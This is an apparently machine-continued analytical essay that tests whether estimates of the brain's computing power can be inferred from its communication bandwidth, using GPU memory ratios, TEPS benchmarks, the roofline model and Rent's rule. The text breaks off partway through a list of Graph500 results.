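Christiano's estimate is 10^14 FLOP/s or less, and the other is 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. The gap between them is larger than it looks, because Christiano's figure is a loose upper bound. To compare the two on the same basis, assume that every neuron fires once per second and that the V100's memory ratio of 100 FLOP per byte applies strictly. A 10-bit spike is 1.25 bytes, so it corresponds to 125 FLOP.

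| | V100 ratio | Supercomputer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per second | 10^11 spikes | 1.8×10^14 synaptic events |
| FLOP per message | 125 | 530 |
| FLOP/s for the brain | 1.3×10^13 | 9.5×10^16 |

The results are roughly 10^13 and 10^17, about 7,600 times apart. Nearly all of the gap comes from fan-out, the number of synapses each spike reaches, because Christiano counts a spike once and AI Impacts counts it once for each of the 1,800 or so synapses. The machines account for only a factor of about four, which is surprisingly little given that one is a graphics chip and the others are room-sized supercomputers. With the higher estimate of 3.2×10^14 synapses, fan-out rises to 3,200 and the supercomputer result to 1.7×10^17.

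The firing rate does not explain the gap between the two results, because changing it scales both by about the same factor. At the energy-based rate of 0.29 spikes per second, the V100 ratio gives about 4×10^12 FLOP/s and the supercomputer ratio gives about 3×10^16 FLOP/s.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the V100's ratio is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the Top 500 scores are for 64-bit arithmetic. A V100 performs fewer 64-bit operations on the same bandwidth, so restating the V100 estimate in 64-bit FLOP/s would lower it further and widen the gap.

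We can check the role of fan-out by changing what we count while using the same chip, the V100. Suppose each synaptic event corresponds to reading one byte, the synapse's weight, from the V100's memory. The brain's traffic is then 1.8×10^14 bytes per second, which at the V100's 100 FLOP per byte gives about 2×10^16 FLOP/s. The V100-based estimate is therefore 10^13 or 2×10^16 FLOP/s depending on what we count, and the higher number is within a factor of about five of the supercomputer result.

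The V100 spends much of its memory bandwidth fetching weights, which the brain doesn't need to do. The brain can therefore do more with each byte it moves, so 10^13 FLOP/s is more likely to be too low than too high. But 2×10^16 FLOP/s is probably too high, because programmers usually have a chip process many inputs at once. The chip then fetches each weight once and uses it many times, so a synaptic event takes much less than one byte of traffic. We can't tell from the V100 comparison where between these numbers the brain belongs.

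### How independent is the TEPS estimate?

The TEPS estimate shares most of its inputs with the mechanistic method, so it is less independent of the usual estimates than AI Impacts had hoped. For AI Impacts,

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × 530.

The part of Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate that deals with synapses is

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × (1 to 100).

Only the last number comes from the supercomputers. Carlsmith's ranges from one FLOP, for the simplest model of a synapse, to 100. About 40 of those 100 FLOP cover a more detailed model of how the synapse's electrical conductance changes, and the rest are a margin for other complications.

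The TEPS estimate is therefore the mechanistic count with a multiplier about five times higher than the largest one Carlsmith considers and 500 times higher than the smallest. If the two estimates use the same number of synaptic events, they can differ only in this multiplier, which measures a different thing in each. Carlsmith's multiplier is the arithmetic needed to model a synaptic event, while AI Impacts' is the arithmetic a supercomputer of the early 2010s could have done instead of following a link.

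The range of 10^16 to 3×10^17 overlaps the top of the mechanistic range, 10^17, but the overlap is not independent confirmation, because any method that starts from synaptic events and multiplies by a factor of ten to a thousand will give a result in this region.

The strict V100 calculation is more independent of the mechanistic method because it leaves out the number of synapses, but it still depends on the number of neurons and their firing rate.

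The midpoint between 10^13 and 10^17 on a logarithmic scale is 10^15, which is also Carlsmith's central figure. This is a coincidence and doesn't confirm that figure, because the midpoint is just an average of two ways of counting a spike. Nobody has argued that the truth lies halfway between counting it once and counting it 1,800 times.

### What forecasters did with the figures

Carlsmith gave little weight to either estimate and included the method mainly in the hope of prompting further work. His doubts about the V100 comparison concerned memory and energy. He questioned the TEPS conversion because the brain may have more relevant links than synapses, or more relevant points than neurons, which would raise the estimate. This could happen if, for example, separate branches of a neuron's dendrites act as units. He suggested that researchers could estimate the brain's bandwidth at different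 distances, and study how engineers trade communication against computation for different tasks and whether the same trade-offs apply to brains.

AI Impacts was mainly interested in prices, and it did not rely on the conversion to FLOP/s either. In 2015, it estimated that enough supercomputing to match the brain's TEPS would cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour, and that the price would fall below $100 per hour in seven to fourteen years. This forecast does depend on a steady ratio between TEPS and FLOP/s, however. The TEPS benchmark was too new to have its own price history, so AI Impacts assumed that TEPS would get cheaper as fast as FLOP/s had, by a factor of ten every four years.

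Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) was the most influential forecast to use a figure for the brain's computing power. It estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In her draft, Cotra thanks Christiano, among others, for the discussions that led to it, and Carlsmith says her work draws on his analysis. But her figure does not seem to come from the communication method.

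Cotra reached her estimate using the simplest form of the mechanistic method. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, she took 10^15 synapses, each active about once per second, and allowed one FLOP for each activation, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s. She then multiplied this by ten as a margin and used 10^16 FLOP/s in several of her calculations.

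Cotra's forecast uses the brain figure as a multiplier. A 32-year-old has lived about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s has performed about 10^24 FLOP by that age. This is her lowest estimate for training. Her highest, about 10^50 FLOP, covers the computation of all animals over evolutionary history. According to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, all her training estimates derive from the same figure for the brain.

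Using a communication estimate instead would probably have changed Cotra's forecast less than one might expect. Her forecast assumed rapid growth in "effective compute", the computation available for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective, puts the assumed growth at 3.6-fold per year. At that rate, multiplying the requirement by ten delays the forecast date by a little under two years, and the full difference between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s shifts it by only about seven years.

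The actual growth rate was about 10.7-fold per year, and at that rate the same distance takes about four years to cover. Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's headline date in the 2050s was about twenty years too late because she misjudged growth, above all in algorithms. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was closer to 200%. When another analyst put the measured growth rates into a 2023 update of her model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. For this kind of forecast, an error in the growth rate can easily matter more than an error of a few orders of magnitude in the brain's FLOP/s.

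Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that transformative AI was much further away, and they thought Cotra's and Carlsmith's figures were far too low. Their own estimate for the brain is 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They misread Carlsmith when they write that his four methods "converge" on a range of about 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith's four methods give different results. The mechanistic method gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the functional estimates run from 10^12 to 10^20, and the limit method gives an upper bound. The communication method gives one estimate of 10^14 or less and another of 10^16 to 3×10^17. Only the second lies between 10^15 and 10^21, the range on which the methods supposedly converge. The ends of that range come from Carlsmith's overall judgment, not from agreement among the methods. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and less than 10% likely that a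 computer would need more than 10^21.

The mistake matters because a reader who knew the communication method only through Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would think that it independently supports a figure of at least 10^15 FLOP/s. But half of the evidence from the method points to a lower figure, and Carlsmith gave little weight to either half.

More recent work takes a number for the brain without revisiting how to derive it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, for example, bases its figure of 10^16 on a 2021 paper by Levy and Calvert and a 2008 review by Sandberg and Bostrom. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* describes its central value as a count of synaptic events that allows for the roughly 95% of neural energy that goes on communication. It uses the energy spent on communication to work out how much is left for computing, whereas Christiano and AI Impacts use the amount of communication to infer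 how much computing there must be.

Nobody seems to have revived the communication method in 2025 or 2026. Bandwidth is a central concern in the literature on simulating brains, but Zanichelli and colleagues calculate computing needs from models of neurons and synapses. Their simplest case uses neurons that add up their inputs and fire at a threshold. A more complex one splits each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets synapses change strength over short periods. They treat bandwidth as a separate requirement for the computer and do not use it to estimate FLOP/s.

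Ma and Guo (2025) made the most similar recent estimate, deriving computing power from storage capacity. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, they simulated small clusters of neurons arranged in a sphere and found that some of them settled into long repeating patterns of activity. They propose that the brain stores information in these patterns, and calculate a capacity of 7.5×10^18 bytes and a computing power of 6.2×10^18 FLOP/s. If we divide the storage into 64-bit numbers, that is between six and seven FLOP per second per stored number.

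Like the memory row in the V100 comparison, this estimate multiplies a stock of information by a rate of use, but the rate comes from a speculative theory of how the brain works and not from any machine. The result is about 60 times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. Ma and Guo defend it by calculating that the brain would then run at up to 79% of the maximum energy efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. This should make us more suspicious of the estimate, because Carlsmith reports that a typical spike in the cortex dissipates more than 10^10 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. A brain that wastes that much energy on each message is unlikely to be close to the physical limit overall.

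## Why computation and communication are linked, and why the link depends on the task

The communication method works only if something keeps computation and communication in proportion. Computer designers try to match the two to save money, because a processor that cannot get data fast enough sits idle, and wires that can deliver more data than the processor can use are wasted. But how much data a processor needs depends on the task and on how much it can hold in its own memory, so a ratio that suits one task can be wrong for another by a factor of thousands.

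### Balanced computers

Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframe computers for IBM, proposed rules of thumb for matching the parts of a computer. Bell, Gray and Szalay (2005) restate them in *Petascale Computational Systems*. A balanced computer needs one bit per second of input and output for each instruction per second, which is eight instructions per byte, and a megabyte of memory for each million instructions per second. Gray and Shenay (2000), in *Rules of Thumb in Data Engineering*, concluded that Amdahl's ratios needed only slight revision after 35 years.

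The ratio has lasted 35 years, which looks encouraging for the communication method, but it summarizes what one group of customers did with their computers. Lewis Flynn, who worked at the company Amdahl had founded, asked Amdahl where the ratio came from, and drew the moral "Know Thy Workload". According to Flynn (1991), in *Amdahl's Rule*, Amdahl and his colleagues had measured the programs that people were running on two early IBM machines, the 709 and the 7090, and found about one bit of input and output per instruction. A two-month study at Lawrence Livermore gave between 1.01 and 1.2 bits, depending on the time of day.

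Other workloads need very different machines. SETI@home searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life on volunteers' home computers, which had slow connections. Bell and colleagues say that a system like this works only for tasks that take at least 100,000 instructions per byte. For the brain's short-distance traffic of 10^11 bytes per second, Amdahl's rule would give about 10^12 instructions per second and the SETI@home figure would give 10^16. Neither figure was meant for traffic of this kind, but the roughly 10,000-fold difference shows how much the estimate depends on the task.

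Kung, in *Memory Requirements for Balanced Computer Architectures* (1986), made the idea of balance precise. A processor in Kung's model has three properties: it performs C operations per second, exchanges IO words per second with the outside world, and has a local memory of M words. A word is one stored number. A task requires some number of operations, C_comp, and some number of words moved in or out, C_io. The processor is balanced for the task if computing and moving data take the same time:

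C_comp / C = C_io / IO, which is the same as C / IO = C_comp / C_io.

The second equation sets the machine's compute-to-bandwidth ratio, in operations per word, equal to the number of operations the task performs for each word it moves. This equation is about as close as computer science comes to a foundation for the communication method. If we know a machine's bandwidth and its task, and know that the machine is balanced for that task, we can calculate how fast it computes.

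Kung asked how designers should respond when processors get faster but wires do not. The usual remedy is more local memory, because a number that stays in memory does not have to cross the wire again. How much more depends on the task. If C/IO doubles, a processor that multiplies large matrices (tables of numbers) needs four times the memory to restore balance. A processor that sorts lists has to square its memory, for example from a million words to a trillion. No amount of memory helps a processor that multiplies a matrix from outside by a single column of numbers, because it uses each entry of the matrix only once.

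### The roofline model

Most machines run many tasks and cannot be balanced for all of them. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, give a simple way to work out how fast a given machine can run a given task:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × FLOP per byte).

Here, "FLOP per byte" is the amount of arithmetic a task performs for each byte that passes between the chip and its main memory. On a graph of speed against FLOP per byte, the formula gives a line that rises until it reaches the machine's peak speed, then stays flat. The corner is at the machine's own compute-to-bandwidth ratio. Bandwidth limits the speed of tasks to the left of the corner, and arithmetic limits the speed of those to the right.

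For the V100 in 16-bit arithmetic, the corner is at 100 FLOP per byte. A task that performs 500 FLOP per byte runs at the full 10^14 FLOP/s and uses a fifth of the bandwidth. A task that performs one FLOP per byte runs at 10^12 FLOP/s, so 99% of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

Many real tasks are of this second sort. Williams and colleagues found that multiplying a column of numbers by a sparse matrix, one that consists mostly of zeros, uses 0.17 to 0.25 FLOP per byte. A three-dimensional Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies, uses 1.09 to 1.64. These figures are for 64-bit numbers. They could be up to four times higher with 16-bit numbers, because the same traffic carries four times as many numbers. Even then, a V100 would run the sparse multiplication at about 1% of its peak and the Fourier transform at about 7%.

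Williams and colleagues also compared two AMD processors, the Opteron X2 and its successor, the X4. The X4 had slightly more than four times the peak FLOP/s but the same socket and peak memory bandwidth, so the corner moved from about 1 FLOP per byte to 4.4. A task that performs one FLOP per byte would therefore run no faster on the new chip. Inferring peak speed from bandwidth would give the same estimate for both chips.

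In this model, the communication method can go wrong even when it compares a machine with itself. Suppose an observer knows that a V100's ratio is 100 FLOP per byte, but can see only how much data the chip is moving. If the task takes one FLOP per byte, the chip moves 10^12 bytes per second, and the observer infers 10^14 FLOP/s, but the chip is performing only 10^12. If the task takes 10,000 FLOP per byte, the chip performs 10^14 FLOP/s but moves only 10^10 bytes per second, and the observer infers 10^12 FLOP/s. The inference is right only when the task sits at the corner, at 100 FLOP per byte. Applying the V100's ratio to the brain's actual traffic therefore assumes that the brain's tasks sit at the brain's corner, and that this corner is in the same place as the V100's.

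### How local memory sets the ratio

The roofline formula takes a task's FLOP per byte as given. Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, had worked out how high this number can go for several common tasks when local memory is limited. They represented a calculation as a game played with pebbles on a diagram. Each point in the diagram is an operation, and lines connect it to the operations that use its result. A red pebble on a point means that its result is in the fast local memory, and a blue pebble means that it is in the large, slow memory outside. The player has only M red pebbles and may perform an operation only when all its inputs have red pebbles. The goal is to finish with as few transfers between the two memories as possible.

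For the ordinary way of multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about n³ multiplications, their proof runs roughly as follows.

1. Cut the whole calculation into stretches, each with M transfers.
2. During one stretch the processor can draw on at most 2M outside values: M that were already in local memory and M that it reads in. It can also leave behind at most 2M results.
3. With so few inputs and outputs, it can do at most on the order of M^(3/2) multiplications. The best it can do is to work on square blocks. Two k × k blocks contain 2k² numbers, and multiplying them takes k³ multiplications to produce k² results.
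4. The calculation therefore needs at least on the order of n³ / M^(3/2) stretches. At M transfers each, that is n³ / √M transfers.

Dividing the n³ operations by the number of words moved gives at most on the order of √M operations per word. A well-written program can reach this limit by working in blocks. The limit applies only to the ordinary method of multiplying matrices, not to faster methods that skip some of the n³ multiplications.

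At the other extreme, adding up a list takes about one operation per word, however large the memory, because the processor uses each number only once. Following links in a graph, as in the TEPS benchmark, takes less than one operation per word.

The table gives the operations per word for two sizes of local memory. The smaller, 65,536 words, is the most each processor had in the Warp, a machine built at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s that Kung uses as an example. The larger, 1.5×10^10 words, is the main memory of a V100 filled with 16-bit numbers. The figures leave out constant factors.

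| Task | Operations per word | M = 65,536 | M = 1.5×10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following links in a graph | less than 1 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| Adding up a list | about 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting, or a Fourier transform | log2 M | 16 | 34 |
| Repeatedly updating a three-dimensional grid | cube root of M | 40 | 2,500 |
| Ordinary matrix multiplication | √M | 256 | 120,000 |
| Matrix times a column, with the matrix generated on the spot | up to M | 65,536 | 1.5×10^10 |

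The last row is the same task that Kung found impossible to rebalance, except that the processor produces the matrix entries itself instead of reading them in. This change moves the task from one end of the table to the other. It matters for the brain because synapses store their own weights.

The table also helps to interpret the V100's off-chip ratio of 330 FLOP per byte, or 660 per 16-bit word. Multiplying very large matrices could use up to about 120,000 FLOP per word, so the V100 has some 200 times more off-chip bandwidth than that task needs. Its designers evidently chose the ratio for a mixture of tasks.

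### Rent's rule

A different line of evidence comes from counting wires. In 1960 E. F. Rent, an IBM employee, noticed a regularity in the company's circuits, and two other engineers, Landman and Russo, described it in print in 1971. Take any block of a circuit and count the components inside it, B, and the connections that cross its boundary, P. Over a wide range of block sizes,

P = k × B^p,

where k is the average number of connections for a single component and p, the Rent exponent, is normally less than 1. With p at 0.75, a block with 10,000 times as many components has only 1,000 times as many outside connections. Each connection then serves ten times as many components.

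Bassett, Greenfield and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks*, asked whether nervous systems follow the same rule. They repeatedly cut each network in half, severing as few connections as they could, and counted the nodes in each part and the connections crossing its boundary. They did this for a small benchmark chip, the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, and two maps of the human brain. One human map joined two regions if their volumes of grey matter varied together across 259 people, which is only indirect evidence of a connection. The other came from tracing bundles of fibres in scans of five people. As a control, they rewired each network at random.

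| Network | Nodes | Rent exponent | After random rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark chip | 440 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| *C. elegans* | 277 neurons | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Human brain, grey matter | 104 regions | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Human brain, fibre tracing | 1,000 regions | 0.78 | 0.86 |

The brain networks and the chip have very similar exponents. Beiu and Ibrahim (2008), in *Does the brain really outperform Rent's rule?*, had reached a similar conclusion by a different method, placing the brain almost at the average of the range for Rent's rule. This is some evidence that evolution and chip design were both constrained by the need to fit a richly connected network into a small space.

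The observed exponents have margins of error of 0.04 to 0.07, so the worm's nervous system is not clearly different from its randomly rewired version. The exponent also depends on how one divides the network. Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2017), in *A method for validating Rent's rule for technological and biological networks*, got exponents from 0.67 to 0.92 for the same worm. For a block 10,000 times larger, an exponent of 0.67 means about 21 times as many components per connection, and 0.92 means about twice as many. The human networks consist of whole brain regions, not neurons, and *The fractal brain* leaves open whether the rule holds for the mammalian neocortex, which makes up most of the human cortex.

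The original rule counts every connection that crosses the boundary. *Network-driven design principles for neuromorphic systems* recommends counting all the connections from one sender as a single connection, because one wire can enter the block and branch inside. The choice makes little difference in ordinary circuits, where most components send their output to only a few others, but a large difference in brains, where it determines whether a spike counts once or thousands of times.

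Networks with similar exponents can also be very different in other ways. *The fractal brain* reports that Rent's rule holds for the connections between regions of the fruit fly's brain. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* compares the fly's wiring with a benchmark circuit with about the same number of nodes. A signal in the circuit typically has to pass through 60 other nodes to get from one node to another, while three quarters of all pairs of neurons in the fly have a path with fewer than three neurons in between.

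Rent's rule counts wires, regardless of how much traffic each one carries. Converting wires to FLOP per byte therefore requires assuming that every wire carries about the same traffic and every component does about the same amount of work. Under those assumptions, operations per word grow as B^(1 − p). For the human networks, with exponents of 0.75 and 0.78, this is roughly the fourth root of the block's size. That would put the brain between sorting and matrix multiplication in the table above, if its local memory grows in step with its size.

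Rent's rule describes how the ratio of computation to communication changes from small blocks to large ones, but it doesn't determine the ratio itself, because it contains no FLOPs. Two systems could both have an exponent of 0.75 while one did a million times more arithmetic inside each component. The rule therefore doesn't provide a number to multiply the brain's bandwidth by, though it supports the idea that brains and chips have similar solutions to their wiring problems and gives a reason to expect different ratios at different scales.

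### Why there is no ceiling

Hong and Kung's bound turns a known amount of traffic into a ceiling on operations, but only for one method of doing one task. The communication method needs a ceiling for tasks in general, and none exists, because some short messages, like the logical formula in Christiano's example, describe problems that take an enormous amount of computation to solve.

*Distributed Computing Economics* (Gray, 2003) describes a task that needs a lot of computation but little communication. A computer receives an encrypted text, the same text unencrypted, and a range of keys to try. The input and output total a few kilobytes, but the search can take days. A 2 GHz processor that executes one instruction per cycle gets through 1.7×10^14 instructions in a day. For 5 kilobytes of traffic, that is more than 30 billion instructions per byte.

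Even Gray's more ordinary examples vary widely. Loading data into a database takes about 1,000 instructions per byte. Finding the stars and galaxies in images from a sky survey takes about 10,000. Rendering the frames of *Toy Story 2* took 200,000 to 600,000, and simulating a crack spreading through an object took more than a million.

Memory sets a general limit on how long a machine can compute without new input before it repeats itself, but this limit is far too high to be useful. A deterministic machine with m bits of memory and no new input must return to an earlier state within 2^m steps, and then repeats itself. With just 100 bits of memory, the limit is about 10^30 steps, which would take 400 million years at 10^14 steps per second.

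The ratio of computation to communication is far higher for a person than for a desktop computer. Lawrence's *Living Together* (2017) compares how fast people can communicate with how fast they can think. Speech carries about 60 bits per second, which Lawrence rounds up to 100. For computation, Lawrence uses an estimate that simulating a brain would need about 10^18 FLOP/s, which gives a ratio of 10^16 FLOP per bit. A desktop computer with 10^10 FLOP/s and a gigabit-per-second connection has a ratio of about 10.

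10^18 FLOP/s is above the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, but replacing it with 10^15 still leaves 10^13 FLOP per bit. Conversely, applying the V100's ratio of 100 FLOP per byte to a bandwidth of 100 bits (12.5 bytes) per second would imply that the brain performs 1,250 FLOP/s. Lawrence's desktop ratio gives almost the same answer, 1,000 FLOP/s, or one FLOP per second for every 100 million neurons.

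This estimate is wrong because speech is the brain's output to other people, while the V100's 100 FLOP per byte refers to traffic between the chip and its own memory. The same method would also fail for a V100. If it ran at full speed to write 50 characters of text per second, it would perform two trillion FLOP for each byte the reader received.

The choice of boundary changes the estimate just as much inside the nervous system. At 100 FLOP per byte, the optic nerve's 100 megabits per second implies about 10^9 FLOP/s. The corpus callosum, at 10^8 bytes per second, implies 10^10 FLOP/s, and Christiano's short-distance traffic implies 10^13 FLOP/s. With speech included, estimates for the same brain at the same ratio span ten orders of magnitude.

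A ratio of computation to communication measured on a machine therefore applies to the brain only if the two are compared at matching boundaries. Kung's model suggests that the task and the amount of memory inside the boundary must match. Suppose one system has 10,000 times the local memory of another, which is roughly how the synapses in half a brain compare with a V100's memory. For the same traffic, it could do 100 times as many operations in matrix multiplication, about 1.4 times as many in sorting, and no more in adding up lists.

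The theory supports a typical ratio of computation to communication for a known task and a known local memory. For the brain, the task is harder to specify than the memory. Suppose the brain's short-distance traffic is 10^11 one-byte words per second, and each word enters a block with a local memory of 65,536 words. If the blocks add up lists, the brain performs about 10^11 FLOP/s. If they sort, it performs about 2×10^12 FLOP/s, and if they multiply matrices, about 3×10^13 FLOP/s. If they multiply incoming signals by weights already stored in the block, the limit is nearly 10^16 FLOP/s.

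## How far the ratio varies among machines

We can test the communication method on computers whose speed we already know. Christiano's criterion is that a sound standard, applied to a V100, should give the V100's own FLOP/s. A ratio taken from the V100 meets this criterion automatically, so the useful test is to use one chip's ratio to predict another's speed.

### Seven chips

The table gives peak ratios calculated from the manufacturers' specifications. Off-chip bandwidth covers traffic to other chips in both directions. Precision is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies or adds.

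| Chip | Precision | Peak FLOP/s | FLOP per byte, memory | FLOP per byte, off-chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 8480+, a server CPU (2023) | 64-bit | 3.6×10^12 | 12 | 9 |
| Fujitsu A64FX, in the Fugaku supercomputer (2020) | 64-bit | 3.4×10^12 | 3 | 41 |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 64-bit | 7.8×10^12 | 9 | 26 |
| Nvidia V100 | 16-bit | 1.25×10^14 | 140 | 420 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 64-bit | 6.7×10^13 | 20 | 74 |
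| Nvidia H100 | 16-bit | 9.9×10^14 | 300 | 1,100 |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit | 2.0×10^15 | 590 | 2,200 |
| Google Ironwood TPU (2025) | 8-bit | 4.6×10^15 | 630 | 3,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 4-bit | 3.5×10^16 | 1,600 | 9,700 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, a wafer-scale chip (2024) | 16-bit | 1.25×10^17 | 6 | about 400,000 |

The V100's 16-bit ratios are slightly higher here than the 100 and 330 behind Christiano's estimate, which uses rounder inputs.

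Applying the memory ratios to Christiano's figure of 10^11 bytes per second for short-distance traffic gives estimates of the brain's computing power from 3×10^11 to 1.6×10^14 FLOP/s. The off-chip ratios vary far more, mainly because of Cerebras's WSE-3. This chip is an entire silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into dozens of chips, and it holds all 44 gigabytes of its working memory beside the arithmetic units. Data moves extremely fast within the wafer but enters and leaves it through ordinary network cables.

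Fugaku's processor has the lowest memory ratio because its designers wanted it to do well on scientific simulations, which often do little arithmetic on each byte. This design also helps on HPCG, a benchmark that solves equations whose coefficients are mostly zero. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) lists Fugaku at 16.00×10^15 FLOP/s and Frontier, an American supercomputer, at 14.05×10^15, although Frontier is three times faster on the standard test. Server CPUs also vary widely in speed. The processor in LineShine, the Chinese machine that now leads the TOP500, performs 60.3×10^12 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, according to *TOP500 at ISC'26* (Cozma, 2026). That is about 17 times the Xeon's speed and close to the H100's.

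### Predicting one chip from another

Suppose an observer knows the V100's two ratios in 16-bit arithmetic, and knows only the bandwidths of three other chips. The observer would predict these speeds:

| Chip | Actual 16-bit FLOP/s | Predicted from memory bandwidth | Predicted from off-chip bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A64FX | 1.35×10^13 | 1.4×10^14 (10 times too high) | 3.4×10^13 (2.5 times too high) |
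| H100 | 9.9×10^14 | 4.7×10^14 (2 times too low) | 3.8×10^14 (2.6 times too low) |
| WSE-3 | 1.25×10^17 | 2.9×10^18 (23 times too high) | 1.25×10^14 (1,000 times too low) |

The method works reasonably well for the A64FX and the H100. It is off by a factor of two to ten, which is small next to Carlsmith's mechanistic range of four orders of magnitude. The V100's 64-bit ratios do about as well on the Xeon, where the memory prediction is 25% too low and the off-chip prediction is nearly three times too high.

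The WSE-3 is the worrying case because its two predictions differ by a factor of more than 20,000, and its actual computing power lies between them. The brain's two estimates also disagree, though only by a factor of about 30, and the brain, like the WSE-3, stores what it has learned right beside the parts that compute. Such a gap in an unfamiliar machine suggests that its layout differs from the V100's and that neither prediction is very reliable.

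These machines are also all silicon chips, made by a few factories for many of the same customers. If the ratio is off by a factor of ten among them, we should expect larger errors for the brain, which is made of cells.

### What precision does to the ratio

The H100 performs 20 FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth in 64-bit arithmetic and 590 in 8-bit arithmetic, so changing only the size of the numbers changes the ratio by a factor of 30.

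The ratio varies with the width of the numbers for two reasons. An 8-bit number takes up an eighth of the space of a 64-bit number, so the same traffic delivers eight times as many numbers. Narrow numbers also need much less circuitry to multiply, because the circuitry for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number's width. Dividing by numbers moved instead of bytes removes the first effect. The H100 then performs 160 FLOP per number at 64 bits and 590 at both 16 and 8 bits, so most of the variation disappears.

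The brain's short-distance traffic of 10^11 bytes per second is 3% of the H100's memory bandwidth. If computing power is strictly proportional to bandwidth, the brain has 3% of an H100's computing power, which is 2×10^12 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic or 6×10^13 in 8-bit arithmetic. Both figures describe the same amount of hardware, so the factor of 30 between them is a less serious problem than it seems, as long as everyone keeps track of units.

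It can be misleading to compare figures in different units, such as the two published estimates, because a V100 performs 16 times as many 16-bit operations per second as 64-bit ones. Carlsmith's mechanistic budget is harder to classify, because it counts operations without specifying their precision. A synapse that stores about five bits doesn't seem to need 64-bit arithmetic, but simulating a neuron's voltage might need more than 8 bits.

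### The drift over time

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) estimates that over the previous 20 years, the peak FLOP/s of server hardware grew 3.0-fold every two years, while memory bandwidth grew 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips grew 1.4-fold.

These differences compound quickly. Over ten years there are five doublings of the two-year period's gap, so FLOP per byte of memory bandwidth grows by

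(3.0 / 1.6)^5 ≈ 23,

and FLOP per byte of off-chip bandwidth by

(3.0 / 1.4)^5 ≈ 45.

The same brain data therefore give different estimates depending on the year of the hardware used. With the V100 of 2017, short-distance traffic gives about 1.4×10^13 FLOP/s. At the trend rate, the estimate would have been 6×10^11 in 2007 and would be about 3×10^14 in 2027. The long-distance estimate would rise from 9×10^9 to 2×10^13 over the same two decades.

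The ratio has risen somewhat more slowly in AI chips than the trend would suggest. From the V100 to the H100, the memory ratio in 16-bit arithmetic doubled in five years, while the trend would give a nearly fivefold increase. From the V100 to Rubin, the ratio rose 11-fold in nine years, compared with 17-fold on trend, and Nvidia got much of that increase by moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers.

The newest chip's ratio may not be the best guide to the brain's. The ratio is still rising, which could mean that engineers are learning and getting closer to the ideal, though this would be more convincing if the ratio were levelling off. It could just as easily be rising because factories have found it easier to shrink arithmetic circuits than to speed up wires, a fact about silicon manufacturing with no obvious counterpart in brains.

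### Updating the TEPS conversion

The AI Impacts estimate used about 530 FLOP per TEPS, a ratio that varied by only a factor of two across its eight supercomputers. Machines have changed a great deal since then, so the comparison is worth repeating.

The FLOP/s scores come from TOP500's *June 2026* list (2026). They are still current, because TOP500 (2026) reported in November that the ten leading systems had not changed. The TEPS scores come from Graph500's June 2025 list, except the one for eos-dfw, a cluster of Nvidia H100s in Dallas, for which NVIDIA reports a later record of 4.1×10^14 TEPS on 8,192 chips.

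| Machine | TEPS | FLOP per TEPS | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts's original sample | | 530 | 9×10^15 to 3×10^17 |
| eos-dfw | 4.1×10^14 | 800 | 1.4×10^16 to 5×10^17 |
| Fugaku | 2.0×10^14 | 2,100 | 4×10^16 to 1.3×10^18 |
| Aurora | 6.9×10^13 | 15,000 | 2.6×10^17 to 9×10^18 |
| Frontier | 3.0×10^13 | 44,000 | 8×10^17 to 3×10^19 |

The last column multiplies each ratio by the AI Impacts range for the brain, 0.18×10^14 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. For Fugaku and Frontier, the calculation scales FLOP/s by the share of cores used in the Graph500 run, about 96% for each, as AI Impacts does. The eos-dfw cluster is not among the leading TOP500 machines, so its FLOP/s is estimated by scaling the figure for Eagle, a Microsoft machine with the same chips, by the number of cores.

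The ratio used to vary by a factor of two among machines, and it now varies by a factor of 55. *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary by Japan's science ministry (MEXT), places LineShine between eos-dfw and Fugaku on the June 2026 Graph500 list. If the scores of those two had not changed, and LineShine's run used the whole machine, its ratio is between 5,400 and 10,800 FLOP per TEPS, which is within the current spread.

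The hardware trend explains part of this. Scaling the original ratio of 530 by ten years of that trend gives 12,000 to 24,000. Aurora's ratio falls inside that range, and Frontier's is nearly twice its upper end. But eos-dfw is built from some of the most arithmetic-heavy chips of its generation and still comes close to the original ratio, so something else must also affect it.

### What a TEPS score measures

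A large part of the answer is software. Four runs in the Graph500 results used H100s, and with Eagle's speed as the yardstick they give very different ratios:

- eos-dfw in November 2025: 800 FLOP per TEPS
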